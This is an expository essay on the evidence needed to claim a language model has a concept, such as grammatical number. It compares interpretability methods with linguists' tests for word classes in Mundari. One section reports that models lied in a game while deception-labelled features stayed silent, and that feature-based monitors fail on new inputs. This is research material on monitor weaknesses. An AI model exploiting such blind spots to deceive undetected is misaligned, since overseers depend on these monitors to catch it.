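# What Evidence Should Establish That a Model Really Has a Concept

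## What is claimed when a model is said to have a concept

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next. Training, not a programmer, sets its rules by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the predictions improve, but this doesn't show what those numbers compute. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out by examining the model's internals. Researchers in this field often report that a model "has" a concept, such as plural or deception. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across different contexts and need not match anything people have a word for. The definition leaves open what evidence would establish that a model has a particular concept.

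Grammatical number is a convenient test case because it is small and readers of English already know the right answers. A present-tense verb agrees with its subject, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". Agreement is harder when other words separate the subject from the verb. In "the keys to the cabinet", the noun nearest the verb is singular, so a program that used only that noun would write "is". *Under the Hood* (2018), an early study of agreement in neural networks, calls a misleading noun like "cabinet" an "attractor". To choose the right verb despite an attractor, a network has to detect the subject's number, store it across the intervening words and work out which noun belongs to which verb.

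Language models are good at making verbs agree with their subjects. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, tested pythia-1b, a small open model built for research, on pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". They counted a pair as correct only if the model preferred the singular verb after the first and the plural verb after the second. The fully trained model got 94.8% of the pairs right. Very early in training it got almost none, because it preferred the singular verb whatever the subject. The behaviour is therefore well established, but there is still dispute about what inside the model produces it and whether "the concept of plural" is a good name for that mechanism.

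### Activations, probes and interventions

As the model processes a text, it computes a list of numbers, called the activation, at each layer and word position. Pythia-1b has 16 layers, and each list has 2,048 entries. Single entries are usually hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for directions instead. A direction is another list of 2,048 numbers. Multiplying the activation by the direction entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score for how far the activation points that way. If the score is high on "keys", "dogs" and "children" and low on "key", "dog" and "child", the direction is a candidate for the concept of plural.

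The usual word for such a candidate is "feature". Barez and colleagues reserve it for structures that both predict a concept and causally affect its expression. Others use it more loosely, for any direction or any unit of a sparse autoencoder (explained below) that someone proposes as representing a concept. The looser sense is safer because it doesn't assume by definition what the experiments are supposed to test.

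A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from activations. For number, a researcher collects activations at many nouns, labels each one singular or plural, and fits a list of weights w and a constant c so that

p(plural | h) = σ(w · (h − h̄) + c)

where h is the activation, h̄ is the average activation, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, use the many-class version of this formula to follow concepts such as part of speech through training. If the probe is right about examples it did not see while being fitted, number is decodable from the activations. Decodability does not imply that the model relies on the information, as Wang and colleagues also point out.

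Finding out what a model relies on requires intervening in its computation. In ablation, researchers remove a component or direction and see what behaviour is lost. Yao and colleagues measured the behaviour as an "agreement gap", the average of log(p(right verb)/p(wrong verb)). In the intact pythia-1b the gap is 3.48, which makes the right verb typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. They then replaced the activations of 18 neurons (single units of the network) and one attention head (a component that carries information from one word position to another) with their averages over many sentences, which removed any information those activations carried about the particular sentence. The gap fell to 0.76, or odds of about two to one.

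Patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. Yao and colleagues ran the model on a sentence with a plural subject, saved the activations of the same 18 neurons and head, and put them into a run on the matching singular sentence. The gap went from +3.48 to −2.29, so the model now preferred "are" after "the key". Changing the noun itself to a plural would have moved the gap to −3.48, so the patch produced 83% of that change.

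Steering adds a direction to the activation, or holds a feature at a strength the experimenter picks. If a plural direction does what its finder thinks, pushing "key" far enough along it should make the model write "are". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) recounts the best-known demonstration of steering. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a feature in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages, and on pictures of it. They fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form. It answered that it was the bridge. Patching at least uses a value that the model computed for some real sentence, whereas a steered value can lie far outside anything the model reaches unaided.

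### Sparse autoencoders

With a probe, somebody has to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that produces candidate features without being told. It learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give the standard form:

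h ≈ b + Dz

Here h is the activation, b is a constant offset, and each column of D is one direction in the dictionary. The list z has one entry per direction, giving the amount of that direction in this activation, and nearly all its entries are zero. An encoder computes z from h. Training then adjusts the encoder, D and b together to make the following quantity small, on average over many activations:

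‖h − b − Dz‖² + λΩ(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rewritten version. The second is the sparsity penalty, in which Ω(z) grows as z uses more or larger entries and λ sets how much reconstruction accuracy to give up for a shorter list. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, enforced sparsity in another common way in some of their autoencoders, by keeping the 32 largest entries of z and setting the rest to zero. They mainly studied Pythia-70m, whose activations have only 512 numbers, and their largest dictionaries for it held 32,768 directions.

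Training gives these directions numbers but no names. A person or another language model reads the texts on which each one is most active and writes a short description, such as "plural nouns". *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) is an influential example. It traces subject-verb agreement to features at the subject that it describes as noun number detectors, which feed later features that promote particular verb forms. But training rewards only reconstruction and sparsity, so features need not match the categories of English grammar. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore treat a feature's description as a hypothesis to test on examples that were not used to write it.

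### Four claims in one phrase

When someone says that a model has the concept of plural, they may mean any of the following.

1. The information is present: one can tell from the activations whether the noun is plural.
2. One identifiable feature carries that information.
3. The model uses it, so that the choice between "is" and "are" depends on it in ordinary operation.
4. It works as a general category, which extends to nouns and sentences nobody used in finding it.

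It is tempting to slide down this list, taking evidence for one line as evidence for the next. Every step can fail.

A model can represent information without having a single feature for it. Suppose a model has one feature for plural people, another for plural objects and a third for plural works of art. A probe trained on all three kinds of noun would predict grammatical number very well. Like any linear probe, it would also return a direction, but one that its own training had blended from the three features. Solinsky and Pakhomov found something close to this in Pythia-70m. One plural feature was strongest on words like "women", "children" and "workers", another on "lamps", "trucks" and "screws", and a third on "poems", "songs" and "saints". It is hard to say how much of this division belongs to the model. They suspect that their autoencoders split some features that should have counted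 as one, and in two larger models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b, a single number feature dominated in all the sentence types they tried.

A feature can also carry information that the model doesn't use. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes how an internal state may hold information relevant to a system's goals, in a format that is easy to read, and still play no part in what the system does. Solinsky and Pakhomov report real cases in Pythia-70m, where some of the features that mark plural nouns have no effect on the verb when altered.

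One of their features passed a causal test. Setting it at the end of phrases like "The man that the dog sees" strongly and consistently produced plural verbs. Without intervention, however, its value followed the number of the noun inside the clause ("dog") rather than that of the subject ("man"), with which the next verb must agree. They concluded that the model does not use this feature at all for agreement across such clauses. A steering result alone would not have revealed that the model normally produces plural verbs there in another way.

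A model can use information that does not generalize. It could in principle have stored, noun by noun, which verb form each takes. It would use that information to choose verbs, but would have no basis for choosing one after an invented noun like "blickets". Pythia-1b generalizes better than this. When Yao and colleagues repeated their patching with nouns not used in the search, it achieved 82% of the full effect, and with new verbs 85%. But when they put an adverb before the verb ("The guard near the doctors often"), the figure dropped to 42%, although the model's own agreement was as strong as before. So the parts they had identified generalize well to new words but poorly to at least one new sentence structure, where other parts of the model must contribute substantially to agreement.

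It can also be unclear whether a category is one of words or of the things they describe. "The scissors are on the table" has a plural verb but may describe one object, while "the furniture is old" has a singular verb but describes several. A feature for "takes a plural verb" and a feature for "more than one thing" would agree on nearly every noun in an ordinary test set, so researchers could label either one "plural".

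Beckmann and Queloz give "has a concept" a strong meaning. They argue that a model has a functional analogue of conceptual understanding when it forms features, as directions, that connect the many ways one thing can turn up in text. They require more than a label. A feature for a particular bridge, for example, must be sensitive (active when the bridge comes up) and specific (most active only then), and they treat the result of steering the model with that feature as evidence that it has a causal role. Sensitivity and specificity are good evidence that a feature carries the information. It is less clear that steering shows the model uses the feature, because a feature in Pythia-70m could drive the verb in sentences where the model did not use it.

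### When somebody acts on the label

These distinctions matter in practice when a safety system relies on a feature. A monitor, for example, watches a model's activations while it runs and raises an alarm or blocks an action when certain features become active. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) tested features related to deception in a game in which models lied. Features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "misinformation in news contexts" mostly stayed inactive while the transcript showed plain lying, so a monitor that relied on those labels would have raised no alarm. Only one feature, labelled "secrecy in interactions", responded reliably. A plausible reason for the failures is that the labels came from texts about deception, which need not be deceptive themselves.

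A monitor built on good features can also get worse when the inputs change. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes one for a toy task, picking out the indirect object of a sentence. On familiar sentences, it separated the cases perfectly and had a false alarm rate of 1% at the chosen setting. The rate rose to 3% on sentences with new content and 4% on rephrased sentences. At 4%, a system that checks a million harmless messages a day would raise 40,000 false alarms.

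*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of SAE features, advises against ever triggering an automated action on a feature's raw activation. In one realistic configuration, 77% of the features that correlated with a concept might have led to actions based on noise. The audit also separately tests whether a concept can be read from a feature and whether the feature can be used to write that concept into the model. In five cases, a feature clearly passed one test and scored exactly zero on the other. Monitoring a model and steering it may therefore require different evidence about the same feature.

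### The describer's problem

Linguists faced a version of this difficulty long before language models existed. Someone writing the first grammar of an undocumented language brings categories from languages already described, usually including their own. They ask a speaker for the word for "keys" and record the answer as a plural noun. English requires a choice between "key" and "keys", but the other language may not mark number at all, or may have a separate form for exactly two. The translation would look the same in each case, and the grammar would wrongly attribute the English number system to the other language. Much of the long argument over whether Mundari, a language of eastern India, has nouns and verbs was about which tests can rule out this kind of projection.

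A researcher who trains a probe on the labels "singular" and "plural" faces the same problem, because the probe can only return those two labels. Solinsky and Pakhomov first assumed that the model would put a "singular" feature on "man" and pass it to the verb, as in a school grammar where both words carry matching values. But they found plural features in every set of sentences and singular features in hardly any. They take this to mean that the model marks the plural and treats the absence of that mark as singular. A two-way probe on the same activations could have scored just as well without revealing this.

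## How linguists decided whether Mundari has nouns and verbs

A linguist can also make the opposite mistake and miss a category for fear of imposing one. The standard example is Mundari, a Munda language with about 750,000 speakers. In 1903 the German missionary John Hoffmann argued in a grammar of Mundari that its words have no part of speech of their own. He called each "a vague elastic word" that could become a noun, a verb or even a conjunction in a sentence. On this view, "noun" and "verb" are European categories that have no place in a description of Mundari.

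Linguists repeated the claim for a century. Heinz-Jürgen Pinnow wrote in 1966 that any word in the Munda languages could serve as the base of a verb, and added that this was generally known. In the 1990s several typologists, who compare languages to learn how far they can differ, cited Mundari as a language whose words don't divide into parts of speech. This mattered because one leading textbook lists the existence of nouns and verbs among the few universals of grammar that have no exceptions, and a single good counterexample would refute that universal. But Evans and Osada (2005) pointed out in *Mundari* that the recent citations all led back to Hoffmann's grammar, and that nobody had added new data.

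### Two words that look like both

The attraction of Hoffmann's view is easy to see from two words, *buru* ("mountain") and *jom* ("eat").

| Mundari | Word for word | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| buru=ko bai-ke-d-a | mountain-they make | They made the mountain. |
| saan=ko buru-ke-d-a | firewood-they mountain | They heaped up the firewood. |
| maNDi=ko jom-ke-d-a | food-they eat | They ate the food. |
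| jom=ko nam-ke-d-a | eat-they get | They got the food. |

(Capitals inside a word stand for consonants made with the tongue curled back.) The last word of each sentence is the predicate, the part that describes what happened. Its endings, *-ke-d-a*, mark a completed action with an object. The word before it is an argument, which names a participant, and has *=ko*, "they", attached. *Buru* and *jom* can each fill either position without changing form.

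In English, too, one can pick up a shovel or shovel snow, and nobody concludes that English lacks nouns and verbs. Evans and Osada therefore distinguished four kinds of language that could produce sentences like those in the table.

In the first kind, every word is a predicate, as in formal logic, where "man" and "run" are both conditions that a thing may satisfy and "the man runs" describes something that satisfies both. In the second, which is Hoffmann's view, a word's meaning is vague until its position completes it. In the third, what position adds depends on the kind of thing the word names, so the word for any tool would mean "use that tool" as a predicate, and the word for any language would mean "speak that language". The fourth kind has nouns and verbs but freely turns one into the other without changing the form, which linguists call zero conversion. English comes close to this.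 To shovel coal is to use a shovel on it, to cup one's hands is to shape them like a cup, and to can fruit is to put it in cans.

Only a language of the first or second kind has a single class where others have nouns and verbs. But well-chosen examples can make any of the four kinds look like the first. Evans and Osada's tests are meant to distinguish a language with one class from a language with two classes and a lot of conversion.

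### Equivalent combinatorics

If two sets of words form one class, all their members should be able to take the same endings and fill the same positions. Evans and Osada call this test equivalent combinatorics, and it is the ordinary distributional test of grammar, applied strictly. In the table above, *buru* and *jom* pass it.

Mundari nouns and verbs look alike in some parts of the grammar but differ in others. Mundari has a word *tan*, "be", for stating who or what somebody is. In "those men are headmen", the word for "headmen" comes just before *tan*. A verb like *hijuq*, "come", can't go in that position, so "these are coming" is ungrammatical when built the same way. Conversely, some words cannot be predicates. One is the city name Ranchi, so a speaker who wants to say "my home town is Ranchi" has to say that it is located in Ranchi.

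A strict version of this test would cover every position in the grammar. Evans and Osada admit that this was too much for an article, so they tested a standard selection of positions.

### Compositional consistency

A form can appear in two positions because it is one word with two uses, or because two related words happen to sound alike. Linguists have to look at meaning to tell which. Evans and Osada count the form as one word only if the positions themselves account for any difference in meaning between the two uses.

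Nootka, a language of Canada's Pacific coast, is a successful case. The words for "man" and "working" can swap places, turning "The man is working" into "The working one is a man". "Man" means "is a man" as a predicate and "the one who is a man" as an argument, and "working" changes in the same way.

Some Mundari words come close. *Dasi*, "servant", can be a predicate meaning "are working as servants", and *mastaR*, "teacher", a loan from English, can mean "is working as a teacher". The ending that marks an ongoing state might add the idea of working, so Evans and Osada give the one-class view the benefit of the doubt here. But other words gain meanings that no ending could explain. *HoRo* means "person" or "member of the Munda people", but when used directly as a predicate it means "speak Mundari".

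They therefore add a further requirement, compositional consistency: whatever a position adds to one word, it must add to all comparable words. These are some of the results when words for things become predicates with an object:

| Word | As a noun | As a verb with an object |
|---|---|---|
| lad | pancake | make pancakes |
| sim | fowl | acquire fowls |
| gaRa | river | dig, as a river does |
| buru | mountain | heap up |
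| kaTu | knife | forge into a knife |
| laTab | scissors | cut with scissors |
| kapi | axe | make into a hunting axe-head; strike someone with a hunting axe |

The words for tools matter most because they also count against the third kind of language. If the added meaning depended on the kind of thing a word names, all the tool words would change in the same way. But one means making the tool, another means using it, and the word for "axe" can mean either.

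The meaning a tool word takes as a verb may be partly predictable. Mundari has separate verbs for cutting with a knife and shooting with an arrow, and the words for "knife" and "bow and arrow" mean making those things when they serve as verbs. Evans and Osada suggest that a tool word means "use the tool" only if no other verb already has that meaning. "Axe" fits this badly, since Mundari also has a separate verb for cutting with an axe. Even a perfect rule would not help the one-class view, because the meaning would still depend on which other words exist, and a word's position in the sentence can't determine that.

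The "scissors" example is weaker than it looks, because the word list at the end of the article classes *laTab* as basically a verb, "cut with a scissor-like motion". If that is right, "scissors" is a noun made from a verb, and comparing it with "knife" compares changes in opposite directions. The rest of the table doesn't depend on this example, and neither does the best evidence that these meanings are arbitrary. That evidence comes from the related language Sora, where the word corresponding to *buru* also means a hill, but as a verb means clearing a hillside to grow dry crops, so speakers of each language have to learn what "to mountain" means.

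### Bidirectionality

A one-class analysis requires that nouns can serve as predicates and that verbs can serve as arguments just as freely. Nootka made the importance of the second requirement clear.

Morris Swadesh had argued in 1939 that Nootka has no separate nouns and verbs, and the pair of sentences about the working man seemed to support this. But in both sentences the argument has an ending that means "the". Forty years later William Jacobsen tested the sentences without the ending. "A man is working" is still grammatical with a bare "man" as its argument, but "A working one is a man", with a bare "working", is not. So the two words behave alike in the positions Swadesh relied on, as predicates and as arguments with the ending, but only "man" can be an argument without it. Linguists took this as evidence that Nootka does distinguish nouns from verbs, though weakly.

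Evans and Osada looked for a similar difference in Mundari. *Jom*, "food", can be a bare argument, as in "They got the food", and so can *dal*, "beat", in a sentence about getting one stroke of a beating. But *om*, "give", and *susun*, "dance", can only be arguments with endings that turn the verb into a small clause. "The one who gave died" is grammatical with those endings and ungrammatical with bare *om*. Because the vast majority of verbs need these endings, Evans and Osada conclude that Mundari fails the test.

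Eva van Lier disagrees in *Parts of speech and dependent clauses* (2009), arguing that the endings are necessary only because the sentence is supposed to be about a person who gives or dances. A verb that keeps its own meaning and refers to the action can appear without an ending, as in the Mundari for "They are tired of sitting". So van Lier thinks the test conflates what a word can mean in a position with whether it can appear there.

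The word list in the original article gives this objection some support. It includes *om* among the verbs that can also be nouns. As a noun, *om* presumably means a gift or an act of giving, and neither can die, so the bad sentence may be bad because of its meaning. In the same list, 27 of 41 basic verbs can be used as nouns, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that "the vast majority" need extra endings. The other 14 include "sit" and "sow", which can appear without extra endings after "be tired of" and "finish".

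Evans and Osada knew about such sentences but set them aside because many languages blur nouns and verbs in that position, as English does with "sowing". They wanted the test to use ordinary subjects and objects. This policy is reasonable, but it makes the result for Mundari depend on which positions one agrees to count. The Nootka result is clearer because "man" and "working" differ there in the most ordinary position a noun can have. In Mundari, the evidence from *tan* is stronger than the evidence from bare verbs.

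### Exhaustiveness

Word classes divide up a whole vocabulary, so the same tests have to give the same results throughout it. William Croft, another typologist, had asked in 2001 whether English would look highly flexible if a small tribe spoke it and the only source were a short, old grammar. Words like "kiss" and "flower", which work equally well as nouns and verbs, could easily give that impression.

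Evans and Osada first compared words with similar meanings. The Mundari word for "mother" can be a predicate, as in "She is becoming a mother", but the parallel sentence with "father" is ungrammatical, and the words for "sister" and for various uncles and aunts can only be nouns. Most animal names can't be predicates, though "tiger" can if it takes a passive ending, which gives the meaning "turn into a tiger". The word for "tamarind" can mean "be sour", while the words for "mango", "banana" and "jackfruit" can't be used as verbs.

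They then counted how many words could be both noun and verb. In their first sample of 105 words, chosen to cover many kinds of meaning, 74 (70.5%) could be both, slightly less than the 72% in the article. Of the 64 words that were basically nouns, 47 (73%) could also be verbs, compared with 65% of their English equivalents. So Mundari was a little more flexible than English in this respect, but far short of the 100% that a single class would require.

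For a second, much larger sample, Osada entered every word from randomly chosen pages of a Mundari dictionary. Of more than 5,000 entries, 3,824 could be a noun, a verb or both:

| Use | Words | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Noun only | 772 | 20.2% |
| Verb only | 1,099 | 28.7% |
| Both | 1,953 | 51.1% |

The article prints the last two shares as 28% and 52%. Either way, the share of flexible words is about 20 percentage points lower than in the first sample.

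Part of the reason is that Evans and Osada had deliberately included in the first sample the words that Hoffmann and later writers used to argue for flexibility. Those writers had picked *buru* and *jom* because each can be both a noun and a verb. A word like "mango", which is only a noun, would not have supported their argument. Any sample that includes words chosen this way will overstate how common flexibility is, even if every example in it is genuine.

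Words picked to show flexibility probably don't explain the whole drop. Removing them would lower the first figure to 51% only if they made up about 42 of the 74 flexible words, leaving 32 out of 63. Evans and Osada suggest that the figure also fell because the dictionary sample contains many obscure words, which are less likely to have developed a second use. So common words represent a vocabulary poorly, even when nobody chose them to prove a point.

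The counts are uncertain because they rest mainly on the dictionary's entries, which can miss uses, with checks by a single speaker, Maki Purti. The article is also inconsistent about the word for "forest", which its word list has as a noun only but its text uses as a verb meaning "plant a forest". But missed uses would have to be extremely common to close a gap of 1,871 words. And many words in the "both" group, like "knife", don't support the one-class view, because they change meaning in ways their position in the sentence can't explain.

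The dictionary was Hoffmann's own *Encyclopaedia Mundarica*, which eventually ran to sixteen volumes. He had lived among Mundari speakers for 22 years before the First World War, when the British evacuated him from India because he was German. He then spent thirteen years in Europe revising the dictionary. A grammarian can choose the examples, but a lexicographer has to write an entry for every word and list its uses. Hoffmann now marked words as nouns or verbs, and he stated that some, including "father", "ginger plant" and a kind of kiln, could only be nouns.

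### The replies

Three commentaries on Evans and Osada's paper appeared in 2005. Croft accepted that Mundari has word classes but objected to how Evans and Osada had chosen their tests. John Peterson defended the idea of flexible words, as did Kees Hengeveld and Jan Rijkhoff in a joint piece.

Peterson drew on Kharia, a related language. As van Lier quotes him, the only real limit on using a Kharia word as a predicate is whether the result makes sense. The word for "table" can mean "become a table" or "turn something into a table", but speakers hardly ever need to say either. Peterson found that Mundari speakers likewise accept "God turned me into a table". On this argument, some of the 772 words that appear only as nouns may do so because nobody has had occasion to use them as verbs.

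It is a good warning against treating a gap in a dictionary as a rule of grammar. But it doesn't explain why "mother" works as a predicate and "father" doesn't, since people become fathers about as often as they become mothers.

Evans and Osada (2005) made two other objections in their response, *Mundari and argumentation in word-class analysis*. Peterson's examples all concern predicates, so they do not show whether verbs can be arguments. The examples also all show the same change of meaning, to becoming or making the thing named, which does not explain "cut with scissors". Evans and Osada did grant that the endings on a Mundari predicate may attach to whole phrases rather than single words. This would help explain why so many words can be predicates, but it would also make that freedom weaker evidence against word classes, since an ending that can follow almost any phrase reveals little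 about the word inside it.

Hengeveld and Rijkhoff went further and defended Mundari as a language with a single flexible class. They argue that a flexible word has one broad meaning and that context determines which part of it is relevant, much as "cousin" covers both male and female cousins. In *Diversity and vagueness in language*, Rijkhoff (2006) illustrates this type of language with the Samoan word *lā*, which means "sun" in "The sun is strong" and "be sunny" in a sentence that literally translates as "The day suns". On this account, Evans and Osada were wrong to demand that meanings change in regular ways, because metaphor is a normal part of language.

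Evans and Osada replied that nobody had stated what the broad meanings are. "Cousin" has a definition, a child of one's parent's sibling, that covers both cases. Hengeveld and Rijkhoff gave no such definition for any Mundari word, and in their sketch of the Samoan example, no element of meaning was common to all the uses.

They also devised a direct check. In Mundari, "be tired of" can take either a noun or a verb, so if *jom* were vague, it could mean either "food" or "eating" after that phrase. But the sentence only means "They are tired of the food", and to say that they are tired of eating, a speaker has to use a doubled form, *jojom*. This is one speaker's judgement about one word, but it is the most telling evidence in the exchange, because the two theories predict different results and the one that treats *jom* as vague gets it wrong.

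Evans and Osada distinguish inventing a metaphor from learning one that has become part of the language. English speakers know that to axe a project is to get rid of it, while Mundari speakers know that their word for "axe", used as a verb, can mean to make an axe. Both meanings may have begun with someone extending the word creatively, but each is now a fact about a particular word that a general rule for predicates would not produce.

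Hengeveld and Rijkhoff also doubted that Hoffmann had changed his mind, because he wrote in the introduction to the encyclopaedia that he had nothing to add to his earlier account. Evans and Osada gave more weight to the entries. For instance, he lists only verbal uses for a verb that means tying a special knot in a carrying net, and the related noun needs an extra syllable inside the word. Hoffmann seems to have given up the claim in practice, though he never withdrew it.

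The exchange did not settle the matter for everyone. Peterson (2010) still described Kharia as having one open class of words that can refer, predicate or modify. But both sides came to accept the tests. Van Lier organizes the case for flexible languages around them, and treats *jom* as an ordinary case of irregular conversion while maintaining that other uses of Mundari words are regular. *Derivation and categorization in flexible and differentiated languages* (Don and Van Lier 2013) also focuses on whether meanings change predictably.

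Linguists disagreed partly because they used "flexible" for two different things. *The economy of word classes in Hiw, Vanuatu* (2017) separates how many classes a word belongs to from how many positions a class can fill. On Evans and Osada's analysis, Mundari *buru* belongs to two classes, as a noun meaning "mountain" and a verb meaning "heap up". The Nootka word for "man" is only a noun, but Nootka nouns can be predicates as well as arguments.

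## Whether the linguists' tests can be applied to a model

Linguists developed their tests for human languages, and it isn't obvious that they work for neural networks. The argument for borrowing them has four steps:

1. Linguists and interpretability researchers both infer hidden categories from behaviour.
2. Both can project their own categories onto what they study, and both can choose examples that favour their conclusion.
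3. The linguists' tests guard against these errors.
4. So a claim that a model has a concept should have to pass comparable tests.

Categories are hidden from linguists and interpretability researchers in slightly different ways. A linguist knows which sentences speakers accept but can't look inside the speakers' heads for anything that corresponds to "noun". An interpretability researcher can read every number the model computes, but the numbers aren't labelled, so the researcher still has to infer the category. The comparison works if "behaviour" includes what the model's internal parts do. If it covers only the text the model writes, passing the tests would show that the model handles plurals well, but not whether any particular feature is responsible.

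In both fields, researchers can project the categories they expect onto the data. A standard argument that English has adjectives as well as verbs is that "tall" needs "is" to become a predicate and "sang" doesn't. Croft (2025), in *Constructions in Typological and Cross-Linguistic Context*, shows that this argument fails in Lao, a language of Southeast Asia. The Lao words for "black" and "die" both serve as predicates without any word for "is", and the words for "black" and "bark" can both directly follow a noun to describe it. An analyst who expects to find adjectives can still keep looking until some construction separates words like "black" from words like "die" and "bark". A researcher who expects a "plural" feature in a model can likewise keep trying layers, sentence types and cut-off values until some combination gives the expected result.

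Projection can also lead researchers to underestimate a model. Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, object that tests of language models often assume that symbolic rules generate human language. When a model breaks a strict rule, testers conclude that it doesn't produce or understand language as people do. If people don't follow strict rules either, the failure counts against the testers' theory of language as much as against the model.

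Selective examples are probably a worse problem for models than for languages. The writers who made Mundari famous had a few striking words to choose from, but someone searching a dictionary of 32,768 directions for a plural feature has far more candidates, and some will fit the label by chance.

It is harder to say how well the tests guard against these errors. Exhaustiveness deals with selective examples directly, as the drop from 70% to 51% flexible words in Mundari shows. A test guards against projection only if it could give an answer the analyst doesn't expect. Croft urged Evans and Osada to tighten their rules about meaning to exclude a kind of language that nobody has found, in which "dance" would mean "be a dancer" as a predicate and "the act of dancing" as an argument. They declined because, if the rules made it impossible to describe such a language, the fact that nobody had described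 one would be uninformative. A probe with only the labels "singular" and "plural" has the same defect, since it can't give any other answer.

Mansfield, in *Word classes*, also criticises the test of compositional consistency. "Catch" means different things in "catch a ball" and "catch a flight", yet nobody thinks these are two classes of word, so Mansfield questions why a change of meaning between noun and verb positions should be evidence of two classes. Evans and Osada would answer that "catch" stays in the same kind of position and has two senses. This reply only partly succeeds, because it depends on having already decided which positions are of the same kind. But failing the test can still count against a claim that a rule is general. If an edit to a model makes "key" plural but turns "dog" into a word about cats, the edit isn't a general way of making nouns plural, though this doesn't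 show that the model has several kinds of plural.

### What the counterparts would be

The table gives a counterpart for each test, with grammatical number as the example.

| Linguists' test | Counterpart in a model | For a plural feature |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional test | The feature is active on the words that the model treats alike | It is active on nouns that go with "are" and "these" |
| Compositional consistency | The same edit has the same effect on different words | Adding it to "key", "dog" or "idea" changes "is" to "are" and little else |
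| Bidirectionality | Exchanging activations works in both directions | A plural activation leads to "are" in a singular sentence, and a singular one leads to "is" in a plural sentence |
| Exhaustiveness | The results hold across the vocabulary | They hold for nouns drawn at random from a dictionary, including rare ones |

Mansfield gives a formal version of the distributional test that makes the comparison more exact. A position is a frame with a gap, such as "these ___ are". Each frame picks out a set of words that fit it: X₁ for one frame, X₂ for another, and so on. An ideal word class would satisfy

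X₁ = X₂ = … = Xₙ

and none of its words would fit any frame outside the list. Mansfield doubts that real languages even come close to this.

If a feature represents plural in general, three sets of words should be nearly the same: the words on which the feature is active, the words after which the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", and the words that the model later refers to as "they". The most informative words are those that belong to some of these sets but not others. "Everyone" takes a singular verb, but people often refer back to it with "they", as in "everyone is here and they are hungry". If a feature is active on both "keys" and "everyone", it matches the pronoun more closely than the verb. A test set that contained only ordinary nouns would not show this difference.

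Bidirectionality is the hardest test to apply to a model. In Mundari, it compares nouns with verbs, each of which is a word class in its own right. But Pythia-70m had many plural features and hardly any singular ones. There may be no "singular" direction to add to "keys", so the only way to make it singular would be to remove the plural mark. A fair version of the test therefore exchanges whole activations between sentences, because requiring two matching directions would penalize a model for marking only the plural.

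### Claims that a distinction is present or absent

Evans and Osada designed their tests for people who claim that a language does *not* distinguish nouns from verbs. Two sets of words belong to one class only if their members fit equally well in every grammatical position, with the same effect on meaning. One position where they reliably differ is enough to refute the claim. Failing the tests shows only that the language has at least two classes. Evans and Osada treat what to call those classes as a separate question.

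Santali, a close relative of Mundari, is an example of how little a single difference between words may establish. Evans and Osada report that a 2001 grammar by Lukas Neukom identifies a group of Santali words that can't combine with demonstratives such as "this" and "that". Neukom calls them verbs, estimates that they make up about a third of the vocabulary, and gives twelve examples. If those examples are reliable, they are enough to show that Santali has some distinction among its words, but not how large the group is. They also don't establish a class of nouns, and Neukom doesn't recognize one, because the remaining words can be either arguments or predicates.

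The standard for showing that a language lacks separate word classes is much higher. A reviewer asked Evans and Osada whether they would demand that 100% of words conform before accepting that a language has only one class. They said they would, with some allowances. Nobody can check every word in every position, so linguists may have to accept the claim provisionally on less evidence. An analyst can also set aside small closed groups of words, and can expect subclasses to differ in finer details.

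The same asymmetry applies to models. If a probe can reliably tell singular from plural nouns that it didn't see in training, that refutes the claim that the activations contain no information about number. But this standard is easy to meet, because a model that predicts different continuations for two words must at some point compute different activations for them. Almost any property that affects what people write next is therefore likely to affect the activations.

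Showing that a model *lacks* a concept would require ruling out much more. A probe may fail because it was applied to the wrong layer, or because the information is in a form that a linear probe can't detect. The feature labelled "deception and betrayal" stayed inactive while a model lied, which made it a bad detector of lying but didn't show that the model had no internal record of lying. Evidence for absence would have to come from many layers, several kinds of probe and the model's behaviour. If replacing "keys" with "key" never changed the model's behaviour, that would be much stronger evidence than one failed probe.

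Interpretability researchers usually claim that a model has a concept, not that it lacks one. The linguists' tests are still relevant, because a claim to have found a concept includes a claim of sameness. If a model has a general concept of plural, it must distinguish "keys" from "key" and also treat "keys", "women" and "poems" alike in whatever depends on number. One reliable difference can establish the distinction. The claim that the model treats all plurals alike covers the whole vocabulary, like the claim that Mundari has a single class of words, and it needs the same kind of evidence. A probe that separates singular from plural tests only the distinction, which is easier to establish.

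### Croft's objection

The tests assume that somebody can decide which positions count. Croft has argued for more than twenty years that the method provides no way to decide this.

A distributional test sorts words by whether they fit a gap in a construction, and different constructions sort them differently. "Black" can go before a noun or after "is". Mansfield notes that "awake" usually goes only after "is", while "entire" goes only before a noun. The comparative of "black" is "blacker", but the comparative of "beautiful" is "more beautiful". In an extreme case, István Kenesei found that no two of the Hungarian words traditionally called auxiliaries have the same set of restrictions. If every construction counts, nearly every word ends up in its own class. Leonard Bloomfield and Zellig Harris, who helped develop the method in the first half of the twentieth century, worried about this.

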